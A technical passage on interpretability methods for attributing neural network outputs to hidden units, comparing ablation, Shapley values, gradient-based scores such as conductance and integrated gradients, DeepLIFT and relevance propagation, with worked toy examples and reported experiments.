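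Components often oppose each other even without ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer added, through much of the network. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions. Since researchers first found backup heads in GPT-2 small, reversal between neighbouring layers can't be the whole explanation.

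Both kinds of response can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports removing, one after another, ten retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the text) from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew, while heads that had been suppressing the answer did so less and had almost stopped by the tenth removal.

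When a counterweight cancels 70% of a component's output, the small effect of ablating that component fairly measures what the pair adds to the intact network. But if the effect is small because a backup takes over, it is little evidence of which unit contributed to the original prediction.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a group whose members earn different amounts in different combinations. Applied to a network, the members are the units. Let N be the set of all n units, and let v(S) be the output score when the units in a subset S work normally and the rest have replacement values. The Shapley value of unit i is

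φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i, and |S| is the number of units in S. The bracket is the unit's marginal contribution, the change in the score when i joins S. The weights make the sum equal to the average marginal contribution over all orders in which the units could join one by one.

The units in the small network can join in six orders. Each unit starts at its baseline of 0 and takes its activation at x = 1 when it joins.

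| Order of joining | h1 adds | h2 adds | h3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1, h2, h3 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| h1, h3, h2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| h3, h1, h2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| h2, h1, h3 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| h2, h3, h1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| h3, h2, h1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Whichever of h1 and h2 joins first reaches the cap and gets all the credit, so each gets half on average. The three values add up to 0.5, which is the change in F. (Methods that follow gradients along a path from the baseline to the input also give h1 and h2 0.5 each.)

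The usual argument for this rule is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms.

- Completeness: the values add up to v(N) − v(∅), the score with all units working minus the score with none.
- Zero contribution: a unit that changes nothing, whichever units it joins, gets 0.
- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every subset containing neither of them get equal values.
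- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two scores, a unit's value for it is the sum of its values for the two.

The proof starts with a simple score, which is c when every unit in some set R is working and 0 otherwise. Units outside R never make a difference, so they get 0. The units in R are interchangeable, so they share c equally. Any score is a sum of scores like this, so additivity fixes every unit's value.

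For the capped pair, the simple scores are 1 for h1, 1 for h2 and −1 for the two together, because the second unit to join adds nothing. So h1's Shapley value is 1 − ½ = 0.5. For min(h1, h2), the only simple score is 1 for the two together, so h1's Shapley value is also 0.5. The Shapley value therefore corrects both the undercounting and the double counting, but a researcher can't tell from it which of the two situations holds. Deleting h1 from the capped pair would leave the output unchanged, while deleting it from min(h1, h2) would reduce the output to zero.

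The Shapley value does distinguish a backup from a counterweight. When a component adds 1 and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the component contributes 1 if it joins first and 0.3 if it joins second, so its value is the average, 0.65. The neuron contributes 0 if it joins first and −0.7 if it joins second, so its value is −0.35, whereas a backup's value would be positive.

### Estimating the values for thousands of filters

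A network with n units has 2ⁿ subsets of units, so nobody can compute exact Shapley values for a large network. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) estimated them for all 17,216 filters before the last layer of Inception-v3, an image classifier. The score v was usually the network's accuracy, so the values measure each filter's contribution to performance over many images rather than to one prediction.

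They removed a filter by fixing its output at its mean over a set of validation images. They didn't retrain the network after a removal, because doing so for every subset would have taken far too much computation.

The program puts the filters in a random order, removes them from the full network one at a time, and records how much the accuracy changes at each step. Each change is one sample of the removed filter's marginal contribution, since removing a filter reverses adding it. Averaging each filter's samples over many random orders gives an estimate that is correct on average and becomes more precise with more samples.

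Early truncation cuts the computation within an order by a factor of about ten. After the program removes about 10% of Inception-v3's filters at random, the network no longer works, and removing more makes almost no difference. So once accuracy falls below a set threshold, the program records a contribution of zero for every remaining filter without running the network again.

The last saving comes from a method for multi-armed bandit problems, where the goal is to find the best of several options by sampling them. Ghorbani and Zou only wanted the top 100 filters, so they didn't need precise values for the others. For each filter, the program keeps an upper and a lower bound on its value, which move closer together with more samples. It stops sampling a filter once the estimated 100th-largest value is no longer between those bounds, with a small tolerance, because the filter is then clearly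 inside or outside the top 100.

Ghorbani and Zou checked the bandit rule on SqueezeNet, a smaller network with 2,976 filters. Plain sampling needed on the order of 100,000 samples per filter, while the bandit version needed fewer than 10,000 for most filters. The rankings from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988. Even with the bandit rule, the Inception-v3 run took 21 hours on 100 machines with 12 processor cores each.

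### What removing the top filters did

Ghorbani and Zou tested Inception-v3 on images they hadn't used to estimate the Shapley values. The intact network classified 74% of them correctly. Removing the 10 filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy to 38%, removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, and removing the top 30 lowered it to chance. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

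Random filters are a weak comparison, because most filters matter little. Ghorbani and Zou ran a more informative comparison, with one-at-a-time removal, for four classes, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values for a class damaged its recognition more than removing those that ranked highest when removed alone. They also compared their method with conductance, a gradient-based score for hidden units. When they ranked filters by conductance, they had to remove about twice as many to bring Inception-v3 down to guessing, and the two methods took a similar amount of computing time.

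This result shows that Shapley values are good for finding a small group of filters whose joint removal hurts accuracy, but not that they are better in general. The test removes filters and measures the damage, which is very close to how the Shapley method assigns its scores. Conductance measures contribution to the output on each image, and Ghorbani and Zou averaged it over only 100 images, whereas the Shapley estimates drew on 25,000.

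Researchers can also use Shapley values to find filters whose removal improves accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou trained SqueezeNet to classify faces as male or female. On a benchmark with equal numbers of black and white men and women, it classified only 54.7% of the black women correctly. They computed Shapley values for accuracy on half of the benchmark, removed the filters with the most negative values and tested the network on the other half. Accuracy for black women rose to 81.9%, and average accuracy rose from 84.9% to 91.7%. Accuracy on the original test faces fell only slightly. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance instead raised the average to 88.7%.

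A similar repair against adversarial attacks was more fragile. These attacks make tiny changes to an image so that the network gives it a wrong label that the attacker chose. Removing 16 filters from Inception-v3 cut one attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 74% to 67%. But a new attack designed for the repaired network could still fool it by working through other filters.

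### Objections to the Shapley value

A Shapley value averages a filter's marginal contribution over subsets of the network's filters, most of which form networks that nobody would run. Removing even one filter can produce activations that no input would cause, and many of these subsets lack thousands. When filters are removed from Inception-v3 in random order, each has about a 90% chance of being removed after the network has already stopped working, when its marginal contribution is close to zero. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on networks that have lost less than a tenth of their filters. These are closer to the full network than the average subset is, but the network wasn't trained to work without those filters either.

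The axioms are also less compelling for parts of a network than for people sharing winnings. Suppose a backup unit stays at zero while h1 is working and replaces it completely when h1 is missing. Adding the backup before h1 raises the score, so the zero-contribution axiom doesn't apply to the backup, and it gets half of the credit. That is reasonable as a measure of what the network can use, but wrong as an account of what produced this prediction, because the backup stayed at zero.

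Symmetry also makes the values depend on how the researcher divides the network into units. If the small network had three interchangeable units under the cap instead of two, each would get ⅓ instead of ½. If a mechanism is spread over a hundred redundant filters, they could all rank below the top 100, while a single filter containing an equally important mechanism would rank near the top. Researchers can avoid this by scoring the hundred filters as one unit, but only if they already know that the filters belong together.

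Averaging over subsets doesn't remove the dependence on the replacement value either. In the small network, suppose a removed unit gets its average over the inputs x = 0 and x = 1, which is 0.5 for h1 and h2 and 1 for h3. With both h1 and h2 removed, their sum is still 1, and F doesn't fall. At x = 1 the Shapley values become 0, 0 and −0.25, so h1 and h2 lose their credit even though the network and the rule for dividing credit haven't changed. Shapley values for the same neuron can therefore measure different things, depending on the replacement value and on v. Ghorbani and Zou replace filters with their means, while Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, set neurons to zero when they use Shapley values to search for a network's weak points. They also use a different v, the change in the network's loss when they add slight noise to the input.

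### Groups of units in language models

Exact shares take little computation when there are very few units. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats a single attention head as a game with three players, which are its query, key and value channels. The query and key determine which positions in the text the head reads from, and the value determines what it passes on. Three channels form only eight subsets, so the head can be run with every subset, using activations from a corrupted prompt in place of the missing channels. The three channels' shares add up to the head's total importance.

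Shapley values have to be approximated for whole models. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) uses a pairwise approximation to estimate them for the 704 attention heads of TinyLlama on 500 school mathematics problems. The most important heads were mostly in the middle layers, 8 to 16. A pairwise approximation keeps only single effects and interactions between two units, so it can fail badly when more than two units overlap. Suppose any one of three interchangeable units is enough to produce the full output of 1. Removing one or two of them has no effect, so all the single and pairwise terms are zero, and each unit gets 0 instead of ⅓.

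In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remove one known group of units and measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining unit grows, rather than averaging over subsets. In the small network, removing h1 raises the effect of ablating h2 from 0 to 1, while the effect of ablating h3 stays at −0.5. They prove that this growth equals the sum of all interactions between the unit and the removed group, including those among three or more units. They also prove that a dormant backup and a unit that does nothing can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact network, so no score built only from those three quantities can tell them apart.

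Gong and colleagues ran their main test on the name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. Ablating the three main heads lowered the margin between the right and the wrong name only from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They then ranked the other 141 heads by how much their effects grew once the three main heads were gone. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed on the intact network. The 94% fell to about 40% when they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

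The method needs two extra ablation runs per candidate, far fewer than a Shapley estimate, but the researcher has to supply the group to remove. It also worked much worse outside this thoroughly studied case. Across twelve tests on other groups of heads and other prompts, the correlation between the ranking and the repair each head actually carried out was positive in eleven but averaged only 0.12.

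## What can gradients say about a unit's contribution?

Ranking the filters of Inception-v3 by Shapley value took 21 hours on 100 machines. A backward pass takes far less computation, but the gradients it produces measure sensitivity, and they can miss a unit's contribution when the output doesn't change linearly between the baseline and the input.

In the small network at x = 1, the slopes are 0 for h1, 0 for h2 and −0.25 for h3. They don't show that h1 and h2 raised the output before it reached the cap, or that h3 moved by 2 rather than by 1.

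### Multiplying the gradient by the activation

If the output were a straight line in a unit's activation h, setting the unit to zero would lower the output by h times the slope. Gradient times activation uses this product to estimate the effect of zero ablation:

F(h) − F(0) ≈ h · ∂F/∂h,

where F(h) is the output score with this unit at h and the other units unchanged. In the small network the products are 0, 0 and −0.5. They equal the ablation effects exactly, because F stays on the same straight piece when any one unit goes to zero. For a baseline other than zero, the slope multiplies the difference between the unit's activation and its baseline activation. Researchers call this attribution patching when the baseline activation comes from a matched prompt.

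Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, used the product to decide which filters to delete from image networks. Their output score is the loss C, and they look for filters whose removal would change it least. Taylor's theorem gives the loss without a filter as

C(0) = C(h) − h · ∂C/∂h + R,

where the remainder R is half of h² times the second derivative at some point between 0 and h. They drop R, mainly because it takes a lot of computation, but also because ReLU networks tend to have small second-order terms. The estimated change in the loss then has size |h · ∂C/∂h|. For a filter, they average the product over all positions in the image, take the absolute value, and average the result over the training images.

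The criterion uses the absolute value of the product because training drives the average slope of the loss towards zero, so a signed average would be close to zero for every filter. The product still varies from image to image. If it follows a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, its average absolute value is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The criterion therefore ranks filters by how much their estimated effect varies between images. Molchanov and colleagues also got better results by ignoring the sign when they measured the exact change in loss from deleting each filter. The network stayed more accurate when they started with the filters that had the smallest absolute changes than when they started with those whose removal lowered the loss.

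To test the estimate, they removed each of the 4,224 filters of a VGG16 network that recognises bird species, one at a time. Within a layer, the average rank correlation between the estimates and the true changes was 0.73, compared with 0.56 for mean activation and 0.27 for the size of the filter's weights. The estimate's correlation was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth. Across all layers it fell to 0.14, because the raw products rank filters in the early layers too high. Dividing each score by the square root of the sum of squared scores in its layer brought the correlation back to 0.73. On AlexNet, however, an older image network trained on the ImageNet photographs, the normalised estimate reached 0.55 across all layers, while the size of the weights, which requires no gradients, reached 0.67.

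Pruning can tolerate such errors because it proceeds in small steps. Molchanov and colleagues delete one filter, train the network briefly, and score the remaining filters again, so deleting a filter can change its partner's score. This cut the computation in a network for recognising hand gestures by a factor of 12.6 and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

### Averaging the slope over inputs

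Leino and colleagues deal with the flat region by averaging the slope over a distribution of inputs P. The internal influence of unit j is

Inf_j = ∫ ∂F/∂h_j · P(x) dx.

If P contains a single input, the influence is just the gradient at that input. To take a baseline into account, a researcher can spread P evenly over the straight line from the baseline to the input. Let α be the fraction of the way along this line. In the small network, h1 + h2 = 2α, which is below the cap for the first half of the line. The slopes for h1 and h2 are therefore both 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, averaging 0.5. The slope for h3 is −0.25 throughout, so the influences are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25.

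This recovers the credit that h1 and h2 had lost. The result is still an amount of output per unit of activation, so it depends on the scale of each hidden unit. In the rescaled network, with h3 = 20x and a weight of 0.025, the influence of h3 shrinks from −0.25 to −0.025. Its contribution should stay the same, because the network is only storing the same quantity in larger numbers.

### Integrated gradients

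A solution for inputs already existed. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan and colleagues multiply the average slope along the line by the distance that the input has moved. The integrated gradient of input i, for an input x and a baseline x′, is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the small network, the slope of F with respect to x is 1.5 before the cap and −0.5 after it. The slope averages 0.5 over a distance of 1, so the integrated gradient of x is 0.5, which equals the whole change in F. The gradient at x = 1 is −0.5, which on its own would suggest that x had lowered the output.

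Their sensitivity axiom rules out scores that fail in this way. If an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero attribution. They use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) to show that gradients violate this axiom. The function rises from 0 at the baseline, x = 0, to 1 at the input, x = 2, but its slope at x = 2 is 0, so the gradient gives x an attribution of 0.

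### Conductance

Dhamdhere and colleagues asked how much of an integrated-gradients attribution flows through a given hidden unit. The chain rule splits the slope of the output with respect to an input into one term for each unit in a layer:

∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j ∂F/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i.

The conductance of unit j keeps only that unit's term and adds up the results over all inputs:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · ∂h_j/∂x_i dα.

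Both slopes vary with α. In the small network, ∂h_j/∂x is 1, 1 and 2 for the three units, which turns the influences into conductances of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. Storing h3 as 20x instead of 2x would not change its conductance, because ∂h3/∂x would be ten times larger and the slope of the output with respect to h3 would be ten times smaller.

| Score at x = 1 | h1 | h2 | h3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
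| Gradient | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Internal influence | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.75 |
| Conductance | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the conductances add up to F(1) − F(0), which is 0.5. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, found a simpler form of the formula that makes the reason easy to see. As the input moves along the line, x_i(α) = x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i), so the distance x_i − x′_i equals dx_i/dα. Moving this factor and the sum over inputs inside the integral gives

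Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · ( Σ_i ∂h_j/∂x_i · dx_i/dα ) dα.

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is dh_j/dα, the rate at which the unit's activation changes along the way. Therefore

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂h_j · dh_j/dα dα.

This is the integrated-gradients formula with hidden units in place of inputs. The only difference is that as the input moves in a straight line, the activations follow the path the earlier layers produce, which is usually curved.

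Completeness also follows from the chain rule. Adding the conductances of all units in the layer gives the integral of Σ_j ∂F/∂h_j · dh_j/dα from α = 0 to 1. The sum equals dF/dα, so the integral is F(x) − F(x′).

The proof requires the layer to carry everything that the output depends on. If some information bypasses the layer, the total leaves out that information's share. Adding conductances from different layers counts the same credit more than once. In the small network, for example, the capped sum min(h1 + h2, 1) could be treated as a unit of the next layer. Its conductance is 1, the same credit that h1 and h2 share.

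A programmer replaces the integral with a sum over n steps. If x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the input k/n of the way along the line, then

Cond_j ≈ Σₖ₌₁ⁿ [slope of F with respect to h_j at x⁽ᵏ⁾] · [h_j(x⁽ᵏ⁾) − h_j(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾)].

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, which cover all the units in the layer. Completeness also lets us check whether we have used enough steps. With five steps in the small network, h1 has a slope of 1 at x = 0.2 and x = 0.4 and a slope of 0 afterwards, so its estimate is 0.4. The three units' estimates add up to 0.3 instead of 0.5. With 101 steps, they add up to 0.49. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the total with the true change and adding steps until the two roughly agree. They usually needed 20 to 300 steps to come within 5%, but as many as 1,000 for a translation system.

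Unlike the simplified sum, Dhamdhere and colleagues' original formula keeps a separate term for each input, so it shows which parts of the input act through a unit. They used these terms to look for units that handle negation in their sentiment classifier. Three filters had high conductance for "this is not good", mostly from the words "not good". In about 4,000 other sentences, the same filters had high conductance for negations and for phrases that weaken a statement, with some stray errors. A different set of filters responded to "not bad", and these were more specific to negation.

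### Where the simpler scores fail

Networks with a single hidden unit make the failures easy to see, because that unit must account for the whole change in the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues give an example of each of three failures. (The first two below correct small misprints in the published versions.)

Gradient times activation can miss a unit's contribution when the output saturates. Suppose a hidden unit is y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises by 1. At x = 1, the output's slope with respect to y is 0, so gradient times activation assigns y a contribution of 0. Conductance assigns it 1, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path, while y moves from 0 to 1, and 0 after that.

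Gradient times activation can also overstate a unit's contribution. Suppose a unit computes y = x, the output is ReLU(y − 1), and x goes from 0 to 1.01. The output rises by 0.01, but the final slope of 1 times the activation of 1.01 gives 1.01, about a hundred times too much. The conductance is 0.01, because the slope is 0 until y passes 1. Gradient times activation can also have the wrong sign. If the output is −y + 2·ReLU(y − 1) and y goes from 0 to 1.2, the output falls by 0.8, but the slope at the end is +1, so gradient times activation gives +1.2.

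Shrikumar and colleagues saw overshooting distort the scores in a classifier of simulated DNA sequences. The network had to detect short patterns that particular proteins bind to. Once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern with a certain strength, its gradient times input jumped, but it rose little for stronger matches. Some weak matches therefore scored far too high.

Internal influence can have the wrong sign even in a linear network. Suppose the hidden unit computes y = −x and the output equals y. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls by 1, and the conductance of y is −1. But the slope of the output with respect to y is +1 everywhere, so the internal influence of y is +1.

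Leino and colleagues reject the conclusion that Dhamdhere and colleagues draw from this example. They distinguish influence, which measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, from attribution, which measures how much of the output a unit accounts for. They argue that completeness is a requirement only for attribution, and they doubt that attribution always needs it. Game theorists use two indices of power, one complete and one not, and Leino and colleagues cite a proof that the right choice depends on how independent the participants are.

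The reply is correct that raising y would raise the output, and +1 describes that influence. But the unit's activation fell in this example, which lowered the output, so its contribution to the change from baseline to input is −1. Completeness is also a weak requirement by itself. In the small network, scores of 0.5, 0 and 0 would add up to the right total but leave out both h2 and h3.

### Conductance in two real networks

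Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the gradient-based scores in their experiment with 100 ImageNet photographs and 100 sentences, where activation poorly predicted the effect of removing a filter. For each photograph, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance out of 5,484 and removed them one at a time. They did the same with the other scores. The correlations between each score and the drop in the output were as follows.

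| Score | Photographs | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |

Gradient times activation did best on both. Dhamdhere and colleagues discount this result because removing one filter at a time is almost the same as computing a slope over a large step, so the test favours a score that estimates that slope. The small network supports their objection, since gradient times activation predicts every single-unit ablation there but still scores h1 and h2 at zero. But the same argument weakens the case for conductance, because a high correlation with single-unit ablations isn't evidence that a score measures contribution. For predicting only what removing one filter would do, gradient times activation is the better choice, and it needs a single backward pass.

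The correlation for internal influence is negative because influence leaves out two factors of the conductance formula, the movement of the input and the unit's response to it. In the sentiment classifier, the numerical codes for words are mostly negative, so leaving out the movement of the input often reverses the sign.

Next they removed filters cumulatively, in order of conductance, until the classifier changed its prediction. This took 3.7 filters on average and 16 at most, and ten were enough for 97 of the 100 photographs. Removing the top ten filters by internal influence changed the prediction for only five photographs. They don't report results for gradient times activation, which would have made the comparison more informative.

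Their other test, which involved no ablation, used four sets of five ImageNet classes: one of dog breeds, one of kinds of boat and two random sets. For each class, they scored the filters on about 30 photographs and kept the few with the highest totals. They then trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of these filters alone and tested it on about 20 further photographs per class. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the accuracy over all four sets.

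| Score used to choose filters | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52% | 48.51% | 55.81% | 60.45% |
| Internal influence | 48.50% | 62.23% | 71.37% | 72.50% |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94% | 76.01% | 79.74% | 84.39% |
| Conductance | 68.85% | 81.58% | 85.99% | 87.79% |

Conductance has a clear lead when the classifier can use only five filters. At 20 filters, its lead over gradient times activation is 3.4 percentage points, or about 14 of roughly 400 test photographs, which could be partly chance. For the boats, internal influence is slightly ahead of conductance at 15 filters, with 71.95% against 70.73%.

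The later version of the conductance paper repeats this test on a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a number or a date. With five filters, the classifier got 86.58% of 566 questions right when conductance chose the filters, compared with 80.58% for internal influence and 73.16% for gradient times activation. With 20 filters, all four scores gave accuracies between 91% and 94%, so the choice of score matters most when choosing very few filters. The test measures whether the chosen filters carry information about the class. A filter can carry such information without the network relying on it, so these results support conductance more as a way to find informative filters than as a measure of contribution.

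### DeepLIFT

Conductance needs many backward passes because it follows the slope along the whole path. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in 2017, needs only one. It replaces the slope at each step of the network with a multiplier, which is the change in the step's output from the reference to the input, divided by the change in its input. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a nonlinear function with one input, such as a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets

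m = Δy / Δs,

where s is the number that enters the function and y is the number that comes out. The program multiplies the multipliers along each route from a unit to the output, adds up the routes, and multiplies the result by the change in the unit's activation. If Δs is very small, it uses the ordinary slope to avoid dividing by almost zero.

In the small network, the capped term min(h1 + h2, 1) is 1 − ReLU(s) with s = 1 − h1 − h2. Between the baseline and the input, s goes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output goes from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is the ratio of these changes, −1 / −2 = 0.5, even though its slope at s = −1 is 0. Raising h1 lowers s at a rate of 1, and the ReLU enters F with a minus sign, so the multiplier from h1 to F is (−1) · 0.5 · (−1) = 0.5. Since h1 moves by 1, its score is 0.5. The score is also 0.5 for h2 and −0.25 · 2 = −0.5 for h3, and all three scores equal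 the units' conductances.

The Rescale rule can give all the credit to one of two units that are both needed. Suppose the output is min(h1, h2), which a network can compute as h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2), and suppose h1 goes from 0 to 3 and h2 from 0 to 1. Both units are needed because the output would stay at 0 if either of them did. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The score of h1 is therefore 3 − 3 = 0, and the score of h2 is 1. Integrated gradients give the same scores, because h1 is larger than h2 everywhere on the path after the starting point, so a small increase in h1 doesn't change the output.

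Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel. It separates the positive and negative changes entering a nonlinear step and averages the effect each has when applied first and when applied second. In the example, the positive change is 3 and the negative change is −1.

- The positive change raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 3 if it comes first, and from 0 to 2 if it comes second. The average is 2.5.
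- The negative change has no effect if it comes first, and lowers the output from 3 to 2 if it comes second. The average is −0.5.

The scores are now 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for h1 and 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5 for h2, which are the Shapley values. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and call the choice between the two answers "somewhat subjective". It depends on the question being asked. Giving all the credit to h2 identifies the unit that was keeping the output low, while an equal split reflects that the output depended on both units.

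RevealCancel can also assign importance to noise. If a ReLU stays off because its input is only weak noise, Rescale gives its inputs scores of zero, but RevealCancel may give them non-zero scores of opposite sign. On the simulated DNA, the best results came from using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected layer, where each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer.

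### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues proposed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. LRP starts from the output score itself and calls it relevance. It then splits the relevance of each unit among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each added to its weighted sum. The basic rule is

R_i = Σ_j (a_i · w_ij / z_j) · R_j,

where a_i is the activation of unit i, w_ij is its weight in the sum that enters unit j, and z_j is that whole sum, including any constant. DeepLIFT passes multipliers backwards and turns them into scores at the end, while LRP computes the relevances directly at every layer, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains.

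At x = 1, the small network's output of 0.5 is the sum of a constant 1, a ReLU term of 0 and −0.5 from h3. Splitting a relevance of 0.5 in these proportions gives 1 to the constant, 0 to the ReLU and −0.5 to h3. The ReLU has no relevance to pass back, so h1 and h2 get 0.

LRP thus gives the three units the same scores as gradient times activation. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the original LRP rules match gradient times input up to a scaling factor, unless they are modified for numerical stability. The basic rule therefore also has trouble with saturation, although Sundararajan and colleagues group LRP with DeepLIFT as a method that steps over flat regions. Modified rules behave differently, and relevance patching uses some of them in place of gradients in language models.

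### Errors and run times on handwritten digits

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje compared DeepLIFT with conductance on a network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST. In each of two convolutional layers, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on the reference, an all-black image, and reset them all to those values together. They measured each method's error as the average size of the difference between the resulting change in the output and the sum of those neurons' scores.

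Their output score was the top class's logit minus the average logit of all classes. They avoided probabilities because completeness has an awkward effect when the output levels off. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of the sum of two inputs, which equals 0.5 at the baseline and flattens out near 1. If one input is 50 and the other 0, the first gets a score of 0.5. If both are 100, each gets only 0.25, although each now adds twice as much to the sum as the first input did before.

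| Score | Error, first layer | Error, second layer | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.9 | 255.5 | 564.1 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.5 | 255.7 | 1,082.6 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale only | 454.4 | 255.1 | 13.7 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale and RevealCancel | 422.2 | 145.7 | 15.3 |
| Gradient times change in activation | 457.3 | 255.3 | 13.8 |

DeepLIFT with both rules had an error 43% lower than conductance in the second layer and 8% lower in the first. Nearly all of the improvement came from RevealCancel. A joint ablation tests how well a score accounts for units that act together, and RevealCancel approximates the Shapley value, so it should do well on this kind of test. Completeness only guarantees that the scores sum to the change in the output when every unit in the layer returns to its reference.

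Conductance, which follows the whole path, did no better here than the slope at the input. Saturation seems to be rare in this network. In the original DeepLIFT experiments on the same digits, which scored pixels, integrated gradients and gradient times input also performed about equally well. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje warn against expecting this in other networks.

The run times, 564 seconds against 15, overstate the inherent difference in speed between the methods. Taking ten times as many steps less than doubled the run time, so most of the 564 seconds can't have gone into the steps. The program also handled one image at a time, and Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje say better batching would speed it up. But even an efficient program has to make ten backward passes for ten steps, while DeepLIFT makes one.

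### The choice of baseline and path

Completeness fixes the sum of the conductances, but that sum depends on the baseline. If the baseline of the small network is x = 0.5 instead of 0, then h1 + h2 starts at the cap and stays there as x rises to 1. F falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and the conductances are 0, 0 and −0.25. The first two units no longer get any credit, which is correct because they contribute nothing to the change in F between x = 0.5 and x = 1.

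Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that carries no signal and has an output score close to zero. A score near zero isn't enough by itself, because one could slightly alter a photograph of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is exactly zero, and attributions measured from that photograph would partly reflect the microscope and the alteration. For text, they replace each word's numerical code with a list of zeros. No real word has this code, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words codes close to zero.

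Leino and colleagues raise the related objection that integrated gradients may rely on inputs unlike those the network learned from. If the baseline is a black image, for example, the method averages slopes over darkened versions of the photograph, and the axioms don't guarantee that the network's slopes there are meaningful. Averaging slopes over real photographs avoids this problem, but then the scores no longer add up to the change in the output.

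The scores depend on the path as well as its end points. If h1 moves first, then h2 and then h3, integrating the slopes gives 1, 0 and −0.5, which is the first row of the table of joining orders used for the Shapley value. Dhamdhere and colleagues prove that, when activations take a limited set of separate values, any method that satisfies three axioms for hidden units is a weighted average of path methods. The axioms are completeness, linearity (the scores for a weighted sum of two outputs are the weighted sums of the scores) and a score of zero for units that never affect the output. The Shapley value averages over paths that move one unit at a time, while conductance uses the single path that the activations take as the input moves in a straight line.

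Integrating gradients along a straight line from the baseline activations to the final ones can contradict the attributions of the inputs. Suppose the output is x1 · x2 and both inputs go from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients give each input ½. Let the hidden units be y1 = x1² and y2 = x2, so that the output is √y1 · y2. Only y1 depends on x1, so it should also get ½. But if y1 and y2 rise together in a straight line, y1 gets ⅓ and y2 gets ⅔. Along the path the activations actually take, y1 = y2², and each unit gets ½. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this example to prove that the path through a hidden layer has to depend on the layers below it.

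### Two ways of writing the same network

DeepLIFT can give a unit different scores in two networks that compute the same function. In one example, hidden unit h1 goes from 0 to 3, h2 goes from 0 to 1, and the output is ReLU(h1 − 1 − h2). The ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the Rescale multiplier is 0.5 and the scores are 1.5 for h1 and −0.5 for h2. A second network computes ReLU(ReLU(h1 − 1) − h2), which always gives the same output if the hidden units are never negative. Its inner ReLU has a multiplier of 2/3 and its outer ReLU a multiplier of 1, so the scores are 2 and −1. Conductance gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both networks.

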